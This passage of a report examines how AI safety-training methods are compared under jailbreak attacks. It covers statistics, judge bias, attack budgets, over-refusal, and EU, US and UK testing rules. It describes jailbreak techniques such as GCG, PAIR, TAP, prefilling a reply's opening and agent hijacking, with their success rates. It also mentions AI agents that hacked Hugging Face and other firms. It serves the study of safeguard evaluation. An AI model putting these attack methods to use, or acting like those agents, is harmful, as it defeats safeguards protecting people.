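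OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) links Astra's greater robustness to new safety training techniques. The refusal rates are better evidence for this than a ranking of whole products could be, but they still compare two models that also differ in pretraining data and in the grading used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't report how Astra performs without the new techniques. OpenAI also tests Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. If many of the jailbreaks in the cyber set had first succeeded against Sol, the comparison would favour Astra.

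Open models raise the opposite problem, because anyone who runs the weights can leave the filters out. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that this open model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 percent when the attacker wrote the opening of its answer. A ranking based on direct requests would have made Kimi look very safe.

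Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their companies' own services, and open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This unequal treatment is fair for its purpose, which is to simulate what a motivated attacker could reach. But an open model that ranks below a closed one in the index may still have had better safety training.

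## When a difference between two methods is real

Even when two models differ only in their safety training and face the same attacks, a gap between the attacks' success rates may come from chance, the judge's mistakes or the way the testers set up the attacks. Any of these can make a tie look like a reversal or hide a real reversal.

### AdvGame and Self-RedTeam

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, which trains two separate language models against each other. The attacker model rewrites a request in two ways without changing its meaning, and the defender model writes two answers to each version. A judge model chooses the better of each pair, and the attacker and defender both learn from its choices through preference training. The judge prefers the answer that steers away from the request more constructively if the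 request is harmful, and the more helpful answer if it is harmless.

In AdvGame, the attacker wins by getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one. If it were rewarded for any bad answer, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Paulus and colleagues compare AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method that does reward the attacker for any bad answer and uses a single model for both roles.

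The table gives the success rates, in percent, of GCG, PAIR and TAP attacks against the trained models on HarmBench goals. All three attacks used default settings. DPO is the main version of AdvGame, and IPO is a variant with a different preference-training loss.

| Base model | Attack | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame (DPO) | AdvGame (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 23.4 | 25.3 | 30.0 |
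| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 37.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TAP | 40.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 25.3 | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 23.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 34.5 | 12.8 | 9.4 |

On Qwen, Self-RedTeam beats the main version of AdvGame under GCG and loses to it under PAIR, which looks like a reversal. To check, compare each gap with its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of goals:

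SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

Here p_A and p_B are the two success rates and n is the number of goals. Paulus and colleagues don't state n, but all four rates match whole numbers of successes out of 320 (75, 81, 119 and 23). Under GCG, the gap is 1.9 points, about 0.6 times the standard error of 3.4 points. Under PAIR, the gap is 30 points, nearly 10 times the standard error of 3.1 points.

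A gap of less than about two standard errors is usually too small to rule out chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the PAIR gap runs from 24 to 36 points in AdvGame's favour. For GCG, it runs from 5 points in AdvGame's favour to 8 or 9 points in Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame is therefore clearly better under PAIR, but the data don't show which method is better under GCG.

The IPO version of AdvGame on Llama is a stronger candidate for a real reversal. It does worse than Self-RedTeam by 10 points under GCG (2.8 standard errors) and better by 13 points under PAIR (4.6 standard errors). Someone who searches a table for reversals will find some by chance, and the paper allows six comparisons with Self-RedTeam under GCG (three versions of AdvGame on two base models). But the 10-point gap still passes the usual 5 percent threshold after a correction for six comparisons.

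A reversal here would not be very surprising, since Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable attacks and deliberately left out strings like those GCG produces. But this choice doesn't explain why the main version, trained on the same kind of attack, did about as well as Self-RedTeam.

### Paired tests

The formula above treats the two methods as if they had faced separate samples of goals, but they faced the same ones. Some goals are easy to achieve against almost any model and others are hard against all of them, so the two results tend to rise and fall together. A paired test, such as McNemar's, removes this shared variation by counting only the goals on which the methods differ. If an attack achieves b goals against method A alone and c goals against method B alone, then

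z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where z again measures the gap in standard errors. GCG achieved 75 goals against Self-RedTeam on Qwen and 81 against AdvGame, so b and c differ by 6 whatever the overlap. If 60 goals were common to both, then 15 belong to Self-RedTeam alone and 21 to AdvGame alone, which gives a gap of 6/√36, or 1 standard error. If all 75 were among AdvGame's 81, the gap is 6/√6, or about 2.4. If the overlap was no greater than chance would produce (about 19 goals), the gap is 0.55, the same as in the unpaired test.

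The same two percentages could therefore reflect noise or be modest evidence against AdvGame. Telling which requires goal-by-goal results, but Paulus and colleagues report only the totals. Publishing a list of successes and failures takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to omit it.

### Few goals and few runs

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that common safety datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. Even with 150 prompts, a measured rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from 42 to 58 percent. When two methods have success rates near 25 percent, an unpaired comparison on 40 goals must show a gap of about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The required gap falls to about 12 points with 100 goals, 7 with 320, and 4 with 1,000.

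Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small test sets. Attacks such as GCG take so much compute that requiring large test sets would exclude many academic groups, and a few dozen goals are enough to establish a very large effect. For example, the 31-point gap in the Qwen3 reversal under GCG is more than six standard errors, so the number of goals isn't a reason to doubt it.

Testing more goals doesn't reduce every kind of chance variation, because attacks and training both start from random choices. For instance, PAIR's results against CAT in the *MIXAT* tests varied widely between runs, and a standard error calculated from one run leaves that variation out. A developer also needs to train several copies to support a claim about a training method rather than one trained model. Paulus and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the apparent reversal with the IPO version might disappear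 if they trained new models with both methods.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

If a judge made the same mistakes on every model, the order would usually survive. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

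TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. For the second, it catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 60 percent. A tester would see a 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable systems, and adding more goals would only make the tester more confident that the difference was real.

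A tester who knows both error rates for each system can recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Developers rarely measure those error rates separately for each model, although the differences can be large. Beyer and colleagues scored more than five million replies with two popular judges, and the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 24 percent on some models and up to 25 percent on some attacks. The gap varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral model, a comparison close to the one a developer makes between training methods. They also cite earlier work in which a judge wrongly flagged circuit-breaker models more often than ordinary ones.

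Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of two commercial models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5 percent and Claude to 78.9 percent (both estimated from a chart), a gap of 2.9 standard errors. When people checked the replies, the figures were 92 and 90 percent, a gap of 0.9 standard errors. Most of o1's original lead arose because the automated judge underrated Claude's safety much more than o1's.

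In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five attacks. An automated judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but by the paper's counts people agreed that only 1,437, or 22 percent, were harmful (the paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were right little more than half the time. Their error rate across all replies is probably lower, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had passed as safe, and those are probably the easiest to score. Still, a judge's verdict of "harmful" is often weak evidence when a model is under attack. Taking a vote among the judges didn't fix this, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

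These errors could change how the attacks rank. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. This correction is rough and may go too far, because an attack with several flagged replies needs only one to be a genuine success. If 20 percent of flagged replies are genuine, the chance that at least one of five independent flagged replies is genuine is 67 percent. Judges' average accuracy rose to 70 percent on the 41 goals that were easiest to judge, but a test with only 41 goals has the wide margins described above.

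AdvGame's 30-point lead under PAIR is larger than any discrepancy Beyer and colleagues found between judges, and its lead under TAP is about the same size, so judge error alone probably doesn't explain it. Judge error could easily explain the two-point gap under GCG, and perhaps the IPO version's ten-point deficit on Llama. Beyer and colleagues recommend that developers check about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, which would catch a large bias but not a small one.

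### Attacks that fit one model better than another

Two models tested with an attack of the same name may not have faced equally strong attacks. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable settings that differed in details such as the chat format and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, but it fell to 47 percent without a system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, it fell from 91 to 63 percent when they overlooked an invisible space token that the model puts at the start of every reply. Mistakes like this produce no error message, and a developer has more reason to look for them when an attack fails on a rival's model than on their own.

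Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a tester lets the model generate can also change the success rate, by up to 30 percent under older scoring methods that search for set phrases.

Some biases come from the training itself. Gradient attacks nearly always try to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues measured how likely different models were to begin that way when someone asked for a harmless blog post. Versions trained with circuit breakers, CAT or latent adversarial training were extremely unlikely to do so, probably because their training data used similar phrases as examples of harmful replies. This makes it harder for GCG with the standard target to succeed on these models, even if they would comply just as readily using a different opening. A tester can reduce this bias by choosing a natural opening for each model and giving every model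 the same search budget.

### One attempt or many

If k independent attempts each have a chance p of succeeding, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, as with the inpainting attack. With p = 1 percent and 392 attempts, that probability is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because it is the number of attempts used in a published comparison between GCG and an attack that varies the model's sampling settings. The comparison reported a success rate of 31 percent for GCG, based on one reply per goal, and 89 percent for the other attack, based on the best of 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG the same number of attempts by testing 392 of the strings it produces during its search.

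The formula applies to one goal at a time, and putting the average success rate into it gives the wrong answer when success rates differ between goals. Suppose every goal has a 2 percent chance of success per attempt against method A, while against method B a tenth of the goals succeed every time and the rest never do. With one attempt per goal, attacks succeed on 2 percent of goals against A and 10 percent against B, so A ranks higher. With 100 attempts per goal, they succeed on 87 percent against A and still only 10 percent against B, so B is the better choice for a developer who expects persistent attackers. Both rankings are correct, and the attacker's knowledge is the same in each.

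Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and near-copies of a failed prompt tend to fail for the same reason. Many tests also make the model always choose its most likely next token, so repeating a prompt produces the same reply. The reliable way to measure the success rate after 100 attempts is to make 100 attempts and publish the rate at several points along the way.

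More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues therefore want testers to report single-attempt and many-attempt results separately, and to allow for false alarms in the many-attempt results.

A single reply may also not show how close a model came to giving a harmful one. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, made three open models begin their replies with each of the 100 most likely first tokens, and sampled 100 continuations from each opening. On some plain harmful requests, the most likely opening never led to a harmful reply. For 34 to 68 percent of those requests, depending on the model, another opening led to one at least half the time. The model might rarely produce that opening in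 ordinary use, but an attacker who can write the start of the reply can always use it.

### Choosing attacks before the defence reacts

Testers often pick attacks that work well on an undefended model and then try them on the defended ones. Zhou and Wang's results suggest that this can underestimate the remaining risk. They ran nine fixed attacks on 100 harmful requests and calculated

risk = the sum, over openings v, of π(v) × h(v)

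where π(v) is the probability that the model begins with v and h(v) is the share of continuations from v that the judge called harmful. They then added a defence that makes each opening less likely in proportion to its measured h(v), and calculated the risk again.

On Gemma 3, one attack rose from eighth place to third when ranked by the risk that remained after the defence. Choosing the attack for each request by its strength before the defence left an average risk of 0.57 after it, while choosing with the defence in mind left 0.87. On Gemma 4, the figures were 0.48 and 0.64. The effect isn't universal, since both figures were below 0.05 on Qwen 3.8 and the top four attacks on Gemma 4 kept their order.

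Zhou and Wang ranked attacks, not training methods, and their defence is a diagnostic tool that needs far too many samples to deploy. But if attacks chosen in advance miss much of the risk for one training method and little for another, a ranking based on those attacks can put the two methods in the wrong order.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything, so researchers usually also measure how many harmless requests it still answers. Paulus and colleagues did this with harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, and the results change how their safety figures should be interpreted. The table covers models built on Llama 3 or 3.1, tested with fixed jailbreaks from HarmBench and the WildJailbreak dataset. GRPO is the version of AdvGame in which the judge scores each answer separately, and LifelongSA is a rival method that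 trains its attacker and defender in turn.

| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvGame (DPO) | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% |
| AdvGame (GRPO) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.3% | 6.9% | 48.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 7.0% | 5.8% | 68.0% |
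| LifelongSA | 1.3% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

Circuit breakers and the main version of AdvGame are about equally safe here, but AdvGame answers many more harmless prompts, so a developer would prefer it on these figures. However, AdvGame did far worse on a set of public role-play jailbreaks, at 42 percent against 1 percent for circuit breakers. Latent adversarial training matches AdvGame in all three columns, but it answered only 62 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words, while AdvGame answered 88 percent. One set of harmless prompts therefore isn't enough to compare methods either.

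The choice of harmful prompts can also favour models that refuse too much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which undefended models were counted as failing 31 to 52 percent of the time without any attack. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that sensibly answers such requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

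When one method is safer and the other more helpful, the safer one should be compared with what the more helpful one would achieve by refusing at random. If the main version of AdvGame refused a random 84 percent of all requests, it would answer 11.2 percent of the harmless prompts, like LifelongSA, and its attack success rates would fall to about 1.2 percent on HarmBench and 1.0 percent on WildJailbreak. LifelongSA does no better than this on HarmBench, at 1.3 percent, but does better on WildJailbreak, at 0.1 percent. The GRPO version beats random refusal on both benchmarks. If the main version refused enough requests at random to match the 45.6 percent of harmless prompts that the GRPO version answers, its attack success rates would still be 4.8 and 4.2 percent. The GRPO version may only be applying a stricter threshold to anything that looks suspicious, much as Claude Fable 5's lead over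 Opus 4.8 under TAP came largely from empty replies. To find out, a tester would have to adjust both versions until they answered the same share of harmless prompts, and then attack them again.

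## What regulators, standards bodies and labs ask for now

Governments in Europe and the US now regulate developers of the most capable models, and public institutes and industry groups have published guidance on testing safeguards. Most of these rules and guidelines are about whether a single model is safe enough to release. Developers have a lot of freedom to choose which attacker to test against, and they can usually comply without running the same attack on two training methods. A developer who suspects that one version of a model is only refusing more often than another can decide whether to run an extra test to check.

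### The EU's testing duty

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models by attacking them. These are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *Article 55* (text from the Future of Life Institute) requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Recital 114* (text from the European Commission) adds that the testing can be internal or independent, as appropriate.

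A provider can do adversarial testing by replaying a file of public jailbreaks or by paying experts to spend a month designing attacks on its safeguards. The words "state of the art" probably rule out the least thorough tests, but the article doesn't specify what the attacker knows, can access or can spend. Annex XI, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, helps a little. It requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria and metrics, and where applicable its arrangements for adversarial testing. A regulator can probably work out from this description what kind of attacker the provider had in mind. But the duty applies to each model separately, so the provider doesn't have to show how the model would have done with different safety training.

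There is a reasonable case for leaving the details out of the law, because attacks change faster than legislation. If the Act, which dates from June 2024, had required testing with GCG, providers would now be legally obliged to run a search that is often less effective than simply rewriting the prompt.

### The Code of Practice

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. Following it is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and most of the relevant providers have signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and attacks that retrain the weights, taking into account how they release the model. A developer who publishes the weights could therefore hardly meet this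 standard by testing against prompt attacks alone. Such tests would have favoured SEAM over TAR in the comparison where editing the weights reversed their order.

The Code lists refusal training as one of several example safeguards, along with filters and restricted access. A company can therefore argue that weak safety training is acceptable because its filters are strong. Allowing this is sensible if the aim is to limit a product's risk, but it means that compliance doesn't show how strong the safety training is.

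Testers must at least match the "model elicitation capabilities" of the misuse actors in the company's own risk scenarios, meaning those actors' ability to get a model to show what it can really do. A company that worries mainly about amateurs could therefore test against a weaker attacker than one that worries about organised groups, and both would be following the Code. A second requirement limits this freedom. When testers assess how well the safeguards work, they must use techniques that are at least state of the art and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

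Whether this amounts to a duty to run adaptive attacks can be read either way, because the measures on testing safeguards don't state that an attack must be designed against the particular safeguard. But after Nasr and colleagues' results, a company would struggle to argue that a fixed set of prompts is the state of the art. The Code also requires evaluations to have internal and external validity, meaning that the result is correct for the test and carries over to real use. A fixed test arguably lacks external validity if it misses most of what a moderately skilled attacker would find. The Commission could settle this by publishing guidance, and the experts who chaired the drafting asked the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to keep issuing guidance as the field develops.

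The Code also requires a company to update its report on a model if new developments undermine its earlier evaluations or materially improve the methods for evaluating models. A published attack that broke a safety training method could trigger this requirement, even if nobody had yet used it on that company's product.

### When the Code compares two models

One part of the Code does involve comparing models. A company that treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model can avoid some of the work, including the usual requirement to bring in outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences. Its safeguards must also have no known differences that the company could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

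The capability tests don help compare two safety training methods, since a method can leave a model's abilities unchanged and still make it much easier to jailbreak. The comparison therefore depends on what the company knows about the safeguards. Suppose it replaces method A with method B, reruns its old jailbreaks, and finds that fewer succeed. It may honestly conclude that the new model is at least as safe. If an adaptive attack would have reversed the ranking, the company wouldn't know, and it could release the model with less outside testing than the model needed.

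The Code tells companies to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information, which should discourage this. A cautious company would test again after changing its training method. But the condition covers only known differences, so a company that has tested less thoroughly may find it easier to meet.

### Access for outside testers and the Commission

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

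The European Commission can also run its own tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that a company's own employees have. The table compares this with what other testers get under the Code.

| Tester | Access to the model | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own team, or outside evaluators it engages | Internal activations, gradients and output probabilities where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safeguards | At least 20 business days for most tests |
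| Independent evaluators after release | The released version and the one with the fewest safeguards, possibly through an interface only | Not specified |
| The Commission and its appointed experts | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies, which may include weights and source code | Not specified |

Twenty business days is long compared with most published tests. AISI's experts needed just over seven hours to break the stronger of the two systems in its trends report. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards also helps with ranking, because a tester who attacks both versions can estimate the safeguards' combined effect. To separate the effect of training from that of the filters, the tester would need a third version with the safety training but no filters, which the Code doesn't specifically ask for.

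It is less certain how much the testers would know about the defence. The Code entitles the first group to the system prompt, relevant training data and past results, as appropriate. It doesn't specifically mention the design of the safeguards, though knowledge of the design changed the result in the last stage of the attack on MELON. A tester with employee-level access working for the Commission could presumably learn the design.

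The regulation also lets the Commission make a company switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, which protects against contamination. Under the Code, companies also promise not to train on independent evaluators' tests without permission and, with rare exceptions, not to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The Commission can legally run a white-box adaptive attack on a deployed model, and can run the same attack on two companies' models, but it has no duty to do either. The AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

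Staffing may be the tighter limit, because adaptive attacks need skilled people. When the Commission published the final Code, the chairs who led the drafting supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the AI Office would need many more technical experts. The first formal cases may also be about a different problem. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

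### California and New York

California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

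The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its use of third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. The law doesn't specify an attacker or a test. A developer could apparently comply by describing either a programme of adaptive attacks or an annual run of old attack templates, provided it then did what it described. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill calls this "a very light-touch approach".

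Critics mostly object that nobody checks compliance. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides disclosure of intentions, but that real safety would need demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required audits. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

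Verification would help, but it wouldn't solve the ranking problem by itself. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company ran its fixed test exactly as promised, the result would be little evidence of how well the safety training works against an attacker who adapts.

SB 53 could become more demanding without an amendment, because one of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a standards body published a protocol for adaptive testing, developers would at least have to explain how they approached it.

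New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. The original version required developers to publish a safety protocol detailing their testing procedures. The amended version requires a framework like California's instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the law is meant to increase transparency, and safety depends partly on how much care developers take.

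New York could fill in the details through rulemaking. The RAISE Act gives that authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet known whether the office will use its authority to regulate testing.

### Guidance from the UK and US institutes

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*. Under the guidance, developers should first state which outcomes their safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they must stop, and on what assumptions. Developers should then gather evidence that the safeguards meet those requirements and plan how to reassess them after release.

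This order helps readers, because they can judge whether the test was strong enough once they know the intended attacker. But the developer still chooses the attacker, so two companies can follow the principles carefully and produce results that aren't comparable.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has white-box, gray-box and black-box categories, which developers can use to describe roughly what a tester knew. It doesn't specify which category developers should test.

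A test by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, is probably the best official evidence that the choice of attacker matters. In January 2025, the institute reported an experiment on agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which planted text makes an AI agent carry out harmful actions. It tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo benchmark, whose strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from the UK institute helped develop new attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's tasks. On tasks they had not used in development, the strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

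The held-back tasks show that the testers had not just found strings that worked on the examples in front of them. The institute also found that making 25 attempts raised the attacker's average success rate across a set of harmful actions from 57 to 80 percent.

The experiment covered only one model, so it can't show a reversal in rankings. A second model that failed 20 percent of the time on the old attacks would have looked almost twice as vulnerable as the one tested, but the 81 percent figure doesn't show how that second model would have done against attacks developed for it. The institute recommended that evaluations keep adapting as new attacks appear, but it had no power to require this.

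### Shared benchmarks

MLCommons, the industry consortium, offers the most direct way to compare two models. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which measures a model's safety score on ordinary hazardous requests, applies a standard set of attacks such as role-play and encoding, and scores the replies with the same automated evaluator. The main result is the "resilience gap":

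gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

The average gap for 39 text models was 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade under attack. Five models that also accept images lost 25.27 points on average.

The gap between a model's safety scores with and without attacks shows how much the ordinary score overstates its safety, but it is a poor way to rank models. Suppose method A scores 95 without attacks and 75 under attack, while method B scores 70 and 60. B has half the gap, yet A is safer in both conditions. The score under attack is a better basis for choosing between them.

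A developer could use this benchmark to compare two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training. The comparison would be fair, but it would cover only an attacker of modest ability. In version 1.0, from 2026, the attacker still sends a single prompt and can't revise it. MLCommons found in the earlier version that each tactic's effectiveness varied widely between systems, which suggests that the ranking depends on the mix of tactics even among simple attacks.

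*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, makes seven recommendations on behalf of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The first two are that companies report performance on shared benchmarks, including how often safeguards block harmless requests, and that they standardise how they report robustness. The robustness reports would cover how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass.

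The third is for companies to give separate results for each major way of deploying a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The next two are for companies to specify how requirements rise as models become more helpful to would-be attackers, and to report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The last two are meant to protect legitimate science, through access programmes for vetted researchers and extra oversight where a company relaxes restrictions for them.

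Some tools for reporting refusals of harmless requests already exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that scores models on refusing unsafe biology requests and answering safe ones, using three domains graded by risk.

GovAI's proposal covers companies' deployed safeguards, so adopting it would not directly show which training method is better. It might also create a practical conflict, because results are easiest to compare when every defence faces identical attacks, but an adaptive attack has to differ from one defence to the next. A shared standard that used identical prompts because they are easier to administer would have the same weakness as fixed tests. GovAI's wording, which refers to how easily someone can bypass a safeguard, would allow a standard to measure the attacker's effort instead.

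### What the labs commit to and disclose

Many developers also have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve of them. All twelve contain commitments to measures that prevent misuse of deployed models. In seven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the developer also says it intends to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluations. This mainly helps show how dangerous a model could be, and a company can do it well without testing how hard the model's refusals are to break.

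The policies describe attackers by their scientific skill. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's first threshold for weapons risks concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the next concerns moderately resourced state programmes. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between novices and experts. These categories are appropriate for deciding how much harm a model's help could do, but they are a poor guide to jailbreaking ability, because someone who knows little biology may be very good at manipulating chatbots, or may copy a prompt from someone who is. A company that tests its safeguards only against "novices" should therefore specify whether they are novices in science, jailbreaking or both.

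Companies publish most of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In California, a developer can now use a system card to meet SB 53's reporting requirements. The law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. It doesn't require them to state what those third parties knew about the safeguards, whether they had more than ordinary access, or how many hours they worked. It also lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets and security.

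Under the EU's Code, a company's report to the AI Office must describe the access and other resources that internal and external testers had. It must also explain how the company scored the tests and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to catch a judge that is wrong most of the time, but not one with a moderate bias. The public gets only summaries, and only where the Code calls for them. So the AI Office may know that one company's testers had access to gradients for a month while another's had only a chat window for a week, but a buyer comparing the two system cards may not.

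Companies sometimes disclose more than the law demands. OpenAI, for instance, publishes separate refusal rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which give some information about the models without their filters. But the industry has not agreed on how to score robustness. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' joint body, declined in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards based on effectiveness, because measuring resilience to new attacks "is an active research area".

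### What no text yet requires

A company can satisfy all of these laws and guidelines without showing that its safety training method is better than the alternatives. The only direct way to show this is to train two versions of the same model with different methods and attack both, and none of them requires that. This is understandable, since regulators care about products and training a second version of a large model is expensive. But unless the labs publish comparisons they have run for their own purposes, evidence for choosing a method will continue to come mostly from academic groups working on small open models.

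There is also no explicit duty to test a safeguard against an attack built by someone who knows its full design. The Code's state-of-the-art requirement comes closest. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is more specific about which attacks a model should withstand, but omits attacks that adapt to the target.

Public claims are even less regulated. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption would probably cover a company that ran a fixed test, believed the result and advertised its new model as "more robust", even if an attack designed for the new model reversed the ranking.

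## Which tests should come before the claim "more robust"

Researchers disagree about what evidence a company should have before it calls one safety training method more robust than another. Some would always test against a fully informed attacker with ample resources. Others would measure how much effort it takes to break each method, test against the kind of attacker the product is likely to face, or run the same fixed set of attacks on every model.

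### Assuming a fully informed attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust. A tester can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. That failure means less if the tester had limited knowledge or computing power, because the limit, not the defence, may have stopped the attack. A method that passes a test without these limits needs no separate test against weaker attackers, since a fully informed attacker can do everything they can. A later leak of the design won't undo the result either.

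Hardly any methods pass this test, which makes it hard to use for choosing between them. Most of the defences Nasr and colleagues attacked failed more than 90 percent of the time. "As hard as possible" also has no natural stopping point, so one team may give up after a day and another after a month. The test is well suited to checking whether a method stops determined attackers, but much less suited to showing whether it stops more of them than another method does.

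### Measuring what an attack costs

Engineers in older branches of security rate a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way. Real attackers have budgets, so a defender only has to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, not impossible. Measuring work factor also separates methods that all fail eventually, which a test with no limit on effort can't do.

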